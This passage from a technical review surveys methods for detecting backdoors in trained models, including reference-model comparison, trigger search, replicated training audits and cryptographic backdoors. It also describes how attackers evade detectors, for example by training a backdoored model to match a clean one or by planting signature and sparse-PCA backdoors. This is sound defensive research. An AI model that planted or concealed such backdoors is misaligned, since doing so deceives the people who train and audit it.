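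The remaining spread comes from the models themselves. Some of it may come from how closely the suspect model matches each reference, and averaging over more references reduces this part. If this part accounts for all 0.3 points and is independent from one reference to the next, about 70 references would make the 0.1-point rise detectable again. But if the spread comes from the suspect model's own training run, averaging doesn't help, because the bank has only one suspect model and more references would only measure more precisely how unusual that model is.

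A small pool of reference models also limits how low the false alarm rate can be. If the suspect model is clean, it has a one in 20 chance of being the most unusual of 20 models. If the bank flags a suspect for being more unusual than every reference model, it therefore needs 19 references to get a false alarm rate of 5 percent, unless it assumes a particular distribution for the differences between clean models.

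Changing the measure can help more than either. Suppose Snoogle's tilt changes half a percent of all applications, all borderline, from approvals to denials. As with the borderline approvals in live use, the disagreement rate stays at 5 percent, but the approval rate falls by half a point. About 16,000 queries would be enough to detect this drop, provided that honest models' approval rates vary by much less than half a point.

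*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) illustrates how much the detection of a backdoor can depend on what is measured. Three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model differed only in their seed, but their accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. This was more than the effect of any change in data or method that the study tested, and it invalidated five conclusions already in the draft. With that much noise, comparing a single suspect model with any number of clean runs would reliably detect a planted loss of accuracy only if it were about 12 points or more. Yet all three models always wrote their reasoning in Greek, as intended, and at similar average lengths of 132 to 152 words. A backdoor that made even a few percent of the reasoning switch to English would therefore be obvious. Not all behavior was steadier than accuracy, however. The share of answers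 that lacked the requested final line ranged from 3 to 41 percent across the same seeds.

### Searching for the trigger

Random sampling doesn't use information from earlier answers. Suppose the trigger is a six-digit code, and each correct digit slightly raises the score of the planted output. A tester who changes one digit at a time needs at most 60 trials to find the code, which random sampling would hit once in a million queries.

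Importance sampling uses this kind of guidance to estimate a probability. The tester draws inputs that are more likely to cause the rare output, then gives each success a smaller weight to correct for the oversampling. In the example, the tester might draw codes in which each digit is correct half the time, so that one code in 64 is the trigger instead of one in a million. Each success counts as 64 millionths of a success. After 640 draws the tester expects ten successes, which give an estimate of 10 × 0.000064/640, which is the correct probability of one in a million.

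Wu and Hilton tested two versions of this on small language models with one, two and four layers. They defined eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, and asked how often the model's top choice for the next token would be a particular target. They measured the true frequencies by running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind, and picked targets with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to produce most of the targets even once.

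Both versions use gradients, which measure how much changing each input token would affect the target's score. The first adjusts the tokens at each position separately. The second changes one token at a time in a complete input, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together. The second version worked better on the larger models, and both beat random sampling. Both need the model's weights and the exact probability of every input under the tester's distribution, which is easy to calculate for random tokens but not for real customers' messages.

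In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that for the rarest targets these searches often find no suitable input and so return an estimate of zero, which is easy to mistake for evidence that no such input exists. Importance sampling is correct on average, but individual estimates can be far off. For example, 999 estimates could be zero and one could be 1,000 times the true value.

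Parulekar and Liu's own method splits the rare event into easier stages. In the six-digit example, the tester starts with random codes, keeps the highest-scoring tenth, makes varied copies of those, keeps the best tenth again, and so on. Six stages, each with a one in ten chance, multiply to one in a million. Parulekar and Liu apply this to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of to text. The method gives fewer estimates of zero, but some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible text. They tested it only on the same three small models.

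Others estimate how often random token sampling leads a model to give a rare answer to one fixed prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of them when it always chose the most likely token. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. They could estimate these rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by altering the model's activations to make harmful replies more likely and then reweighting the results.

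In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause an unmodified model partway through many replies. They use the model's activations to judge which beginnings are most likely to turn harmful, copy those, drop some of the others, and reweight the beginnings so that the total probability stays the same. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a more general framework for rare events in complete replies. This work and that of Angell and colleagues are useful against a backdoor mainly if the tester already has a triggered prompt, or if the planted behavior occasionally appears without one.

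### Extrapolating from what the tester has seen

A tester can also estimate the frequency of a rare event without observing it. The better of Wu and Hilton's methods for this records the activations just before the model chooses a token. It splits each activation into a part that pushes toward the target token and a remainder, then pairs every part with every remainder, as if the two were independent. From 65,536 recordings this gives about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, enough to estimate frequencies near one in a billion. The method did better than random sampling but worse than their importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu found that it tends to overestimate the frequency, especially for the rarest targets, because the two parts are not independent.

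*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that uses no samples. The method approximates how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer, and its advantage over random sampling increases as the event becomes rarer. The result applies to simple networks with random weights, so it so far provides little evidence about trained models.

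Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across prompts. For each prompt in a test set, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply shows the behavior in question. If prompt i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of seeing the behavior at least once in n prompts is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

so 100,000 prompts with a probability of one in 100,000 each give a 63 percent chance. The prompts with the highest probabilities usually dominate this risk, and a small test set may not contain any of them. Jones and colleagues therefore study how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. They transform each probability to −ln(−ln p), fit a straight line to the ten highest values against the logarithm of the number of prompts, and extend the line.

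Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁵. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6. Along the line, it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 4.17 and then 3.47. The worst prompt in 100,000 should therefore have a probability of about 3 in 10,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst result from 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the truth. The method works with black-box access by sampling many replies to each prompt, but it needs far fewer queries if the model's provider reveals token probabilities. They assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and did not try the method on prompts from a different distribution.

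### Triggers that give no partial response

All the guided searches need some sign of progress. In the six-digit example, the tester finds the code in 60 trials only because a partly correct code changes the score. If the model responds only to the complete code, the other 999,999 codes look equally wrong. Gradients may then give no useful direction, and splitting fails because the tester cannot tell which tenth of the codes contains the right one. The tester has to return to random sampling, which needs 3/p queries.

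Extrapolation also fails, because it assumes that rare behavior is an extreme form of what the model does on ordinary inputs. A backdoored model might have an elicitation probability of one in a billion on every prompt without the trigger and 100 percent on every prompt with it. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test set of 1,000 almost certainly contains none, and the line that Jones and colleagues fit would describe only untriggered prompts. With the signature backdoor, a forecast from untriggered inputs would be the same whether or not the backdoor existed.

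Wu and Hilton point out that the probability of an output can be easy to estimate even when searching for an input that produces it is hopeless. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. No one can feasibly find an input that gives a particular output, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of its probability, one in 2²⁵⁶. Someone who found the checksum circuit from the simpler backdoor could use the same reasoning to work out that one random input in 2ⁿ passes the check, but they would already have found the backdoor.

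A rare trigger phrase that someone trains into a model may be less well isolated. Part of the phrase might already make the planted output a little more likely, which a tester could use to search for the rest. The training might also change the model's outputs slightly when the trigger is absent. The tester would then have a small difference to measure in every query instead of a large one in every millionth, but would need a reference pool good enough to distinguish that difference from normal disagreement among clean models.

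## Experiments with pools of reference models

Researchers have detected backdoors using fewer than 30 reference models by looking for off-trigger differences, the changes a backdoor causes on inputs without the trigger. Most of their evidence comes from small image classifiers. In the two most relevant studies, the tester also knows what data and method the trainer agreed to use, so a suspect model trained as agreed should differ from the reference models only by chance.

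### Learning from examples of backdoored models

Earlier testers used much larger pools. Two methods from around 2020, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) and Universal Litmus Patterns, use a meta-classifier, which classifies models instead of images. The tester trains a thousand or more clean and backdoored models, gives them all the same inputs, and trains the meta-classifier to recognize the backdoored ones by their outputs.

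Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Model X-ray*, prepared MNTD with 1,024 clean and 1,024 backdoored models. This took 12 to 20 hours, depending on the task, and MNTD then judged a suspect model in less than two seconds. Its judgments were barely better than guessing. The AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Averaged over seven kinds of backdoor, MNTD's AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.60 on four image-classification tasks.

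This is probably because a meta-classifier learns from backdoors the tester planted, and a real attacker may plant a different kind. The tester can instead learn how clean models behave and flag any suspect model that behaves too differently from them.

### A secret order from a consumer authority

In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) imagine a consumer protection authority that investigates companies selling model training by posing as an ordinary customer. The authority gives a company a dataset and a full training recipe, receives a model, and has to decide whether the company planted a backdoor in it. It can't just repeat the training and check that the two models are identical, because the company doesn't guarantee that its training can be reproduced exactly.

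The authority looks for semantic backdoors, whose trigger is a kind of natural image instead of an added pattern. For example, a classifier for ten kinds of animals and vehicles might label any picture of fruit "horse". A company could also use landmarks or styles of clothing as triggers.

Before judging the company's model, the authority trains a reference pool of 14 clean and 14 backdoored models. The clean ones follow the recipe and differ only in their random seeds. For each backdoored one, the authority adds images from an unrelated category to a randomly chosen class. It doesn't know which category the company might have used, so it can't test for that one directly.

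It then scores the suspect model:

1. Run the suspect model and a clean reference model on the same set of images, and record each model's logits. These are the scores it gives to the classes before converting them to probabilities.
2. For each image, calculate the cosine distance between the two lists of logits, which is 0 when the lists are proportional and grows as they diverge.
3. Take the standard deviation of these distances over all the images as the distance between the two models.
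4. Repeat this for every clean reference model. The suspect's score is the median of the distances.

Suppose there are three classes, and the two models give an image the logits (4, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0). Both choose the first class, but the cosine distance between their logits is 0.06. If the second model's logits were (1, 4, 0), the distance would be 0.53. The standard deviation is large when two models agree closely on most images and differ sharply on a few.

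The authority uses the backdoored models in the pool only to set a threshold. If the clean models scored between 0.10 and 0.14 and the backdoored ones between 0.18 and 0.30, it would flag any suspect that scores above 0.16. When the two groups overlap, it chooses the threshold with the highest Youden's J, which is the share of backdoored models flagged plus the share of clean models cleared, minus one. A perfect test has a J of 1, and guessing gives about 0.

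Berta and colleagues treated each of the 28 models in turn as the suspect and used the other 27 to set the threshold. A J of 0.86 therefore means that the test classified 26 of the 28 correctly.

### Results by type of image

The authority can choose which images to compare the models on. Berta and colleagues tried ordinary test images, the training images and random noise. They also made two sets of images for each suspect model. The adversarial images are test images changed slightly to increase the model's error. The inverted images are synthetic images that the model assigns to a class even though they look unlike that class's training images.

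The table shows J for two ten-class tasks, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, and for VGGFace2, where the model had to recognize 100 people. "Robust" models come from adversarial training, in which the trainer slightly alters every training image to make the model misclassify it, then trains on the altered version. The alterations changed each pixel's brightness by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Images for the comparison | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, robust | Imagenette, ordinary | Imagenette, robust | VGGFace2, ordinary |
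|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Inverted images | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Training images | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random noise | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 | −0.43 |

On robust models of both ten-class tasks, ordinary test images separated all 28 models correctly. The backdoors worked, with an average attack success rate of about 90 percent on ordinary CIFAR-10 models and no noticeable loss of accuracy. With stronger adversarial training on CIFAR-10, J was again 1.00. The authority writes the recipe, so it can ask for adversarial training whether or not real customers would. Berta and colleagues don't explain why adversarial training helps. Perhaps it discourages models from relying on incidental details, which honest models may pick up differently.

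Detectors that examine one model at a time did much worse. K-Arm tries to reconstruct a small trigger pattern, which a semantic backdoor doesn't have. Its J was 0.36 on the ordinary CIFAR-10 models and 0 on the robust ones. SODA looks for one class that behaves unlike the others, and its J was at most 0.21 when Berta and colleagues planted backdoors in all ten classes at once. This change made backdoors easier to detect by comparison with clean models, with a J of 1.00 for every set of images except noise.

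The face-recognition results give reason for caution. Test images gave 21 correct verdicts out of 28, but inverted images gave 15 and noise gave 8, which is worse than chance. Training images did best, with 24, although they did relatively badly on most other tasks. Berta and colleagues suggest that the lack of adversarial training may explain these results. It is also possible that learning the trigger changed the model less here, because the trigger was one more person's face, which is much closer to the model's normal inputs than fruit is to animals and vehicles.

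With only 28 models, the results are less precise than they look. At the usual 95 percent confidence, a J of 0.86 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79 percent, and even 28 correct verdicts out of 28 show only that the true accuracy is at least about 90 percent. There were also 100 possible combinations of image set, distance measure and averaging method. Berta and colleagues chose the cosine distance and the standard deviation because they did best on some of the pools in the table, so those results are probably a little too high. Later tests of the same choices on other network designs were reassuring, with test images giving a J of 1.00 on two designs and 0.86 on a third.

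Some versions of the test need more than black-box access. Making adversarial or inverted images requires gradients, which in practice means having the weights. Versions that use test images, training images or noise require only the model's outputs, but the distance measure that worked best needs logits, which many services don't return. An authority that receives the whole model can compute both gradients and logits.

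### Why a backdoor shows without its trigger

Berta and colleagues also tested their models on unfamiliar images that belonged neither to the task nor to the backdoor. Clean models assigned these images to some classes more often than others. Many backdoored models tended to assign them to the class with the backdoor.

Suppose a company trains a classifier to label fruit "horse". Fruit and horses have little in common, so the easiest rule for the network to learn may be to label as "horse" both horses and anything that resembles none of the ten classes. It might then label a picture of a lamp "horse" too. An authority with pictures of lamps could notice this without thinking to test fruit.

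The tester can exploit the effect more deliberately with inverted images. The tester starts with a training image of a horse and takes its features, the numbers the suspect model computes just before the logits. The tester then searches for different features that the model would still classify as a horse, and uses a small generator network to produce a picture with those features. For one model with the fruit backdoor, the pictures looked like fruit. A clean model gives such pictures quite different logits from the suspect's, so the distance is large.

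Random noise also looks nothing like the training data, but it usually gave the worst results, so being unfamiliar isn't enough. The images probably need enough natural shape and texture to activate what the network learned from the planted category.

It is less obvious why ordinary test images work so well. The logits include a score for "horse" even when the picture shows a ship, and training that score to respond to fruit may shift it slightly for ships too. Such a shift could leave every label unchanged yet be consistent enough to measure over thousands of images. Berta and colleagues consider the effect intuitive but offer no mathematical account of it, so nobody can yet predict from theory how large it will be for a new task.

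### Repeating short stretches of training

Many customers can't afford to train 28 models of their own. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing models trained by several cloud companies instead.

The client chooses a primary server to carry out the whole training run and divides the run into segments of k steps. For some segments, the client also sends the same starting model, data and instructions to the other servers. When the models come back, the client compares them:

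1. Measure the distance between every pair of models. Sixteen servers give 120 pairs.
2. Sort the distances and find the tightest cluster of the size that the honest servers should produce. Eight honest servers form 28 pairs, so the client looks for the 28 neighboring distances with the smallest variance.
3. Take one server's distances to the other 15. If it is honest, seven of these are distances to other honest servers and should resemble the cluster.
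4. Check this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how differently two sets of numbers are distributed. If every group of seven neighboring distances differs from the cluster at the 1 percent significance level, flag the server.

Identifying honest models by clustering works if they end up close together and malicious ones end up far from everything else. The malicious servers must plant different backdoors and not collude, because several copies of the same backdoored model would form a tight cluster of their own. The client also needs a lower limit on the number of honest servers, to know what size of cluster to look for.

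Jia and colleagues measure distance with a method called Zest, which needs only the models' outputs. The tester divides a reference image into segments, hides different segments at random, and records how the outputs change. The tester then fits a simple linear model to estimate how much each segment counts toward each class. The estimates for many reference images form a signature for each model being compared, and the distance between two models is the cosine distance between their signatures.

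In the main experiment, eight honest and eight malicious servers continued training a CIFAR-10 classifier from the halfway point, for five passes through the data. The malicious servers used eight different backdoors, some with visible patches and others with distortions too slight for a person to notice. Over 15 runs with various datasets and settings, the test judged 239 of 240 servers correctly, or 99.6 percent. The error appears to be a false alarm, since one honest server had a p-value of 0.002 and every malicious server had one below 0.001. Jia and colleagues note that a stricter significance level of 0.001 would have avoided it, but they could only know this after seeing the results.

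The test is easier here than in the mystery-shopping study, because all the servers start from the same model and train only briefly. This limits how far honest models can diverge, as with Chang and colleagues' language models that shared a pretraining run. The client can reduce the variation further by shortening the segments, but models must then be sent back and forth more often.

When Jia and colleagues began at the start of training, when small random differences have large effects, accuracy fell to 74 percent. A learning rate ten times higher also scattered the honest models too widely for the client to find their cluster. They argue that a backdoor planted early is a minor worry because later honest training tends to erase it, and they confirmed this on one CIFAR-10 model.

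If the primary server planted a backdoor in an earlier segment, every server inherits it through the shared starting model, and honest servers still pass the test. The test can therefore find tampering only in the segments that the client repeats.

### The chance of checking the right segment

If training takes T steps and the client repeats m segments of k steps, the chance of checking any particular step is m·k/T. This is also the chance of catching an attacker who tampers with only one step, assuming the comparison always detects tampering in a segment it covers.

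Jia and colleagues give an example with 45 segments of 2,000 steps, or 90,000 steps in total. If the client repeats nine segments, the chance is 9 × 2,000/90,000, or 20 percent. Repeating all 45 raises it to 100 percent.

An attacker who has to reinforce the backdoor takes a greater risk. Suppose it tampers with five of the 45 segments, and the client chooses nine at random. The chance that the client misses all five is

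(36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32)/(45 × 44 × 43 × 42 × 41) ≈ 0.31,

so the client catches the attacker 69 percent of the time.

With n servers, the extra training is m·k·(n − 1) steps. Repeating nine segments on eight servers adds 126,000 steps, so the client pays for 2.4 training runs instead of one. Repeating every segment on 16 servers means paying for 16 runs. Calculating the distances also takes the client additional time.

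The client can't save much by using only a few servers. Jia and colleagues needed about six honest ones to keep the accuracy above 95 percent, because with fewer the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has too little data. Six were enough whether there were eight servers in total or 22. Another statistical test gave perfect results with only five servers in total, but Jia and colleagues chose its threshold by looking at their own results and don't claim that it would work elsewhere.

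### Detecting the difference without training a pool

A tester who has only the suspect model can sometimes compare it with something other than reference models. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, do this for object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around the objects in a picture. A detector first proposes many candidate boxes and then discards most of them. Wang and colleagues count how often each class appears among the candidates for clean pictures and compare this with the class's frequency in the training data.

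Each class makes up roughly the same share of a clean model's candidates as it does of the objects in the training data. Backdoors shifted these shares even without a trigger. Those that made the model label other objects as a chosen class made that class more common among the candidates, and those that made the model miss objects of a chosen class made it rarer. This off-trigger difference is unusually clear because it suggests what the backdoor does.

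The method averaged 97 percent accuracy across 288 models, but Wang and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize accuracy on the same models they were testing. The average AUROC was 0.87 on a further 360 models with other backdoors and network designs. The method doesn't need a model's weights, but it does need the candidate boxes, which a service may not return.

The method is also sensitive to small choices. For one combination of network and dataset, raising the minimum confidence for counting a candidate from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered the average accuracy from 95 to 68 percent. If the tester gets the class frequencies of the training data from the untrusted trainer, the trainer could misreport them.

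Su and colleagues' own detector uses even less information, only the label the model gives each input. The tester takes three clean images, blends them in 10,000 different proportions, and maps the label the model gives each blend. In a clean model, the labels of the three original images cover large areas of the map, but in a backdoored model these areas are usually smaller and surrounded by the attacker's chosen label, which sometimes covers 80 to 90 percent of the map. Su and colleagues think the backdoor creates a shortcut to that label, so even moderate changes to a clean image can make the model choose it.

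With 20 maps, the tester needs 60 clean images and 200,000 queries. The better of two methods for scoring the maps had an average AUROC of 0.89 to 0.98, depending on the task, but it did worse when the attacker had poisoned only 1 percent of the training data. One backdoor, which warps the image slightly, enlarged the clean areas instead of shrinking them, so a tester who expected them to shrink would have judged the model unusually clean.

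Even this method needs some reference models. A tester has to know how large the clean areas normally are, and Su and colleagues found that the right threshold varied from one dataset to another. They estimated it from a small set of models they already knew to be clean or backdoored.

Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, search for the trigger instead of using reference models. Their program starts with a random candidate, such as a patch of colored pixels, makes small changes to it, and mostly keeps those that push more images toward one label. If it finds a candidate that works on nearly every image, the model has a backdoor or an equally serious accidental weakness. They report almost perfect results. But the tester has to know what general form the trigger might take, which may not be possible for a semantic backdoor. A partly correct trigger also has to have some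 effect, and with the signature backdoor it has none.

### Costs and false accusations

Berta and colleagues estimate that their method takes about 100 times as much computation as training a single model. The pool accounts for a factor of 28, and adversarial training multiplies this by about four if finding the worst alteration takes three extra steps for every training step. The authority can reuse the pool for any number of companies, as long as none of them learns what the test task is. A bank that outsources its training because it can't afford to train one model couldn't afford this method either.

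Both studies assume that the customer supplies the training data and knows the training recipe. If Snoogle trains the loan classifier on its own private records, the bank can't build a proper reference pool, however much it spends. Models borrowed from other lenders would normally disagree with Snoogle's model far more than retrained copies do.

Mystery shopping also tests the company, not the model a customer will use. A company that suspects a test can deliver a clean model. Even if it suspects nothing, it may cheat only some customers. If it plants a backdoor in one order in 50, a single secret order has at most a 2 percent chance of containing one.

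A high score can have causes other than a backdoor. Berta and colleagues mention a dishonest company that saves money by training for fewer passes than it promised, and a careless one that ignores part of the instructions. They rightly argue that customers would want to know about these failures too, but a regulator needs to know what caused the score before accusing a company of planting a backdoor.

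Jia and colleagues showed the same problem more clearly by varying how well one kind of backdoor worked. The backdoored models stayed just as far from the clean ones even when the attack success rate was no better than chance. The distance therefore measures how much the server departed from the agreed training, but it is weak evidence of whether the departure produced a working backdoor.

As in live comparison, false alarms can far outnumber correct detections. Suppose that one company in 100 plants a backdoor in every order, and that the test misclassifies one in 14 clean models and one in 14 backdoored models, which gives a J of 0.86. Among 1,000 companies, the authority would flag about nine of the ten guilty ones and about 71 innocent ones. If it placed a second order with each flagged company, and the errors were due to chance, only about five innocent companies would fail twice. But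 an innocent company that always trains for too few passes would fail every time.

A bigger pool would allow a stricter threshold. Berta and colleagues found that the average J hardly improved once the pool had more than a few models, which suggests that a small pool is enough. But J weights false alarms and missed backdoors equally. An authority that wants a false alarm rate of 1 percent, and makes no assumptions about how clean models are distributed, needs at least 99 clean reference models, by the same reasoning used to show that a rate of 5 percent requires 19.

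### Attackers who know the test

An attacker who knows how the tester measures distance can train the model to keep that distance small. Berta and colleagues simulated a company that trains a clean model, then plants a backdoor in a copy while penalizing any difference between the two models' logits on clean training images. The more heavily the company weighted this penalty, the harder the backdoor was to activate.

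They then tested the authority on a more realistic mixture of companies, using robust Imagenette models. Of the 50 suspect models, 25 were clean, 10 had ordinary backdoors, and 15 had backdoors that the company had tried to hide. The authority's pool was also larger, with 90 clean models and 90 backdoored ones, some of which had hidden backdoors.

Inverted images gave a J of 0.72, or 43 correct verdicts out of 50. Ordinary test images, which had separated the original 28 models perfectly, gave 0.48, or 37 out of 50. The difference makes sense because the company had trained its models to match a clean one on ordinary images, while inverted images lie far from the clean training data, where the penalty has less influence. With pools of 28 models, the average J was 0.68 for inverted images and 0.39 for test images.

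Universal Litmus Patterns, the older meta-classifier, scored 0.28 with all 180 models, or 32 correct out of 50. Berta and colleagues note that the comparison is a little unfair, since that method relies on the suspect model's trigger matching those in the pool.

Jia and colleagues tried several attacks on their own test. When the client compared weights directly, a malicious server could avoid detection by using a very low learning rate, which kept its weights close to the starting point. This did not work against Zest, because the model's behavior still changed. Other attackers trained the backdoored model to imitate a clean one on partly hidden images like those Zest uses. Their models came closer to the honest ones but never close enough to pass, and knowing the exact reference images helped only slightly.

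These results are encouraging, but the designers of the tests came up with the attacks themselves. Berta and colleagues describe their attack as a best effort and say they can't rule out a better one. The drop from 1.00 to 0.48 also shows how much a detector's performance can depend on whether the attacker has prepared for it.

An attacker who used the signature backdoor would not need to train the model to hide it, because the backdoor would not change the logits on the authority's test images and so would not change the score.

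## Undetectable constructions tested in working networks

Researchers have built several of these backdoors into ordinary image classifiers. The signature backdoor works almost exactly as Goldwasser and colleagues described it, because it doesn't change the classifier. A backdoor meant to hide from someone who reads the weights has to change the classifier, and there is much weaker support for the claim that the versions built so far are undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues note that work on practical image classifiers relies on computational or empirical notions of undetectability, not on the statistical closeness that they prove for their own networks.

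### A signature check beside an image classifier

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) put a signature-verification routine beside ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*. The attacker hides a short message and its signature in the lowest-order bits of an image, and a decoder reads those bits from every input image. If the signature is valid, the routine replaces the classifier's answer with a wrong one.

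On CIFAR-10, the classifier with the backdoor scored 92.29 percent when the signatures were invalid, exactly what the clean classifier scored on the same images. With valid signatures it scored 0.80 percent. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the scores were 80.11 percent with invalid signatures and 1.03 percent with valid ones. Moving the signature by one pixel left the backdoor inactive.

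An Ed25519 signature fits easily in the 3,072 numbers that make up a CIFAR-10 image. Signatures in Dilithium2, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, need more than 19,000 bits, so Ngo and colleagues could use it only on the larger ImageNet images.

The proof shows that comparing answers offline cannot expose this backdoor, and the identical accuracies support this. But a tester can measure how long the answers take. Decoding a Dilithium2 signature took up to 25.8 times as long as the classification itself. The decoder has to examine every image, so a tester with a clean ResNet-18 on similar hardware should notice the delay even on ordinary images. This is an inference, because Ngo and colleagues did not test whether anyone could detect the backdoor this way. A faster decoder would shorten the delay, and a company that runs the model on its own computers could blame slow answers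 on many other things.

Ngo and colleagues also argue, without measuring it, that further training cannot remove the backdoor because the verification routine is separate from the classifier's weights. The argument is sound if the buyer retrains or prunes only the classifier, but a buyer who receives the whole system can find the routine and delete it.

The same routine also has legitimate uses, such as letting a model's owner trace a leaked copy. Ngo and colleagues tested this by simulating 100 customers, each with a copy of the model tied to a different key. When queried with its own key, each copy gave all the expected answers on 100 test images. It matched another customer's expected answers at most 23 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 2 percent on ImageNet.

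### Cryptographic circuits inside a transformer

In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues used cryptographic functions to build backdoors into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes these backdoors as unelicitable but not fully white-box undetectable. Unelicitable means that no polynomial-time attacker can make the planted behavior appear, even with access to the weights.

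A tester who reads the weights might therefore recognize the circuit and know that the model has a backdoor, but still be unable to find a prompt that activates it. The same is true of the signature backdoor.

Testers can't include a triggered prompt in an offline comparison if nobody can find one. They would have to detect a difference on inputs without the trigger, and a circuit that passes ordinary inputs through unchanged would produce none. This is also inferred from the definition, not measured.

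### A sparse secret in a pre-trained classifier

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, try to hide backdoors in networks that people use, so that even someone who inspects the weights can't detect them. They start from Goldwasser and colleagues' ReLU network, in which finding the secret direction means solving sparse PCA. The proof for that network compares backdoored weights with honest weights, which come from a known random distribution, but the distribution of an ordinary trained classifier's weights is unknown.

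Choudhary and colleagues get around this by making their own distribution. They add random noise to some of the weights in the last layers of a trained classifier and use this noisy copy as the "clean reference". The backdoored model gets the same kind of noise plus an extra component along a secret direction. They prove that telling the two apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA if the extra component is small enough compared with the noise.

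The trigger is a faint pattern that changes each pixel by at most 24 on a scale of 0 to 255. It shifts the network's internal features along the secret direction, and the altered layers turn that shift into a higher score for the attacker's chosen class.

The guarantee is weaker than the one for signatures. A tester's advantage shrinks toward zero as the layers get wider, but nobody has shown that it becomes negligible in the cryptographic sense, and known algorithms for sparse PCA are fast enough to rule that out.

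The experiments covered a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (a transformer adapted for images). Each was trained on three datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign). The table gives percentages averaged over ten random seeds. The last column shows the attack success rate after a defender trained the final layers for 20 more passes over a few hundred clean images.

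| Task and network | Accuracy before | Accuracy with backdoor | Attack success | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 | over 99 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | over 99 |
| SVHN, convolutional | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
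| SVHN, transformer | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| GTSRB, transformer | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

The attack works best on the transformer, where it lowers accuracy by at most 1.4 points, compared with 5.9 to 9.1 points on the other two networks. Its success on traffic signs varies widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points, although an attacker could discard the attempts with low success.

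Fine-tuning is an unreliable remedy. It nearly eliminated the backdoor in two of the nine cases and left it almost untouched in three. It also restores accuracy much faster than it removes the backdoor, so a buyer who checks only accuracy could wrongly conclude that the model has recovered. After one pass, the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 was back to 79.1 percent accuracy, close to the original 80.2, while the trigger still worked more than 99 percent of the time.

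### What the three detectors found

Choudhary and colleagues ran three detectors on ten pairs of models for each task and network, with one backdoored model and one noise-only model in each pair. All three detectors are designed to reconstruct a trigger. Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small change that moves every image into one class, FeatureRE searches the network's internal features, and UNICORN searches both the image and the internal features.

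Each table cell shows how many of the ten backdoored models the detector flagged, followed by how many of the ten noise-only models it flagged. Dividing these counts by ten gives the true and false positive rates.

| Task and network | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4 and 3 | 10 and 10 | 1 and 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
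| CIFAR-10, transformer | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| SVHN, convolutional | 1 and 3 | 9 and 8 | 0 and 0 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 2 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 9 and 4 |
| SVHN, transformer | 6 and 4 | 0 and 0 | 5 and 7 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 2 and 1 | 10 and 10 | 1 and 0 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 3 and 5 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 2 |
| GTSRB, transformer | 5 and 7 | 0 and 0 | 5 and 0 |
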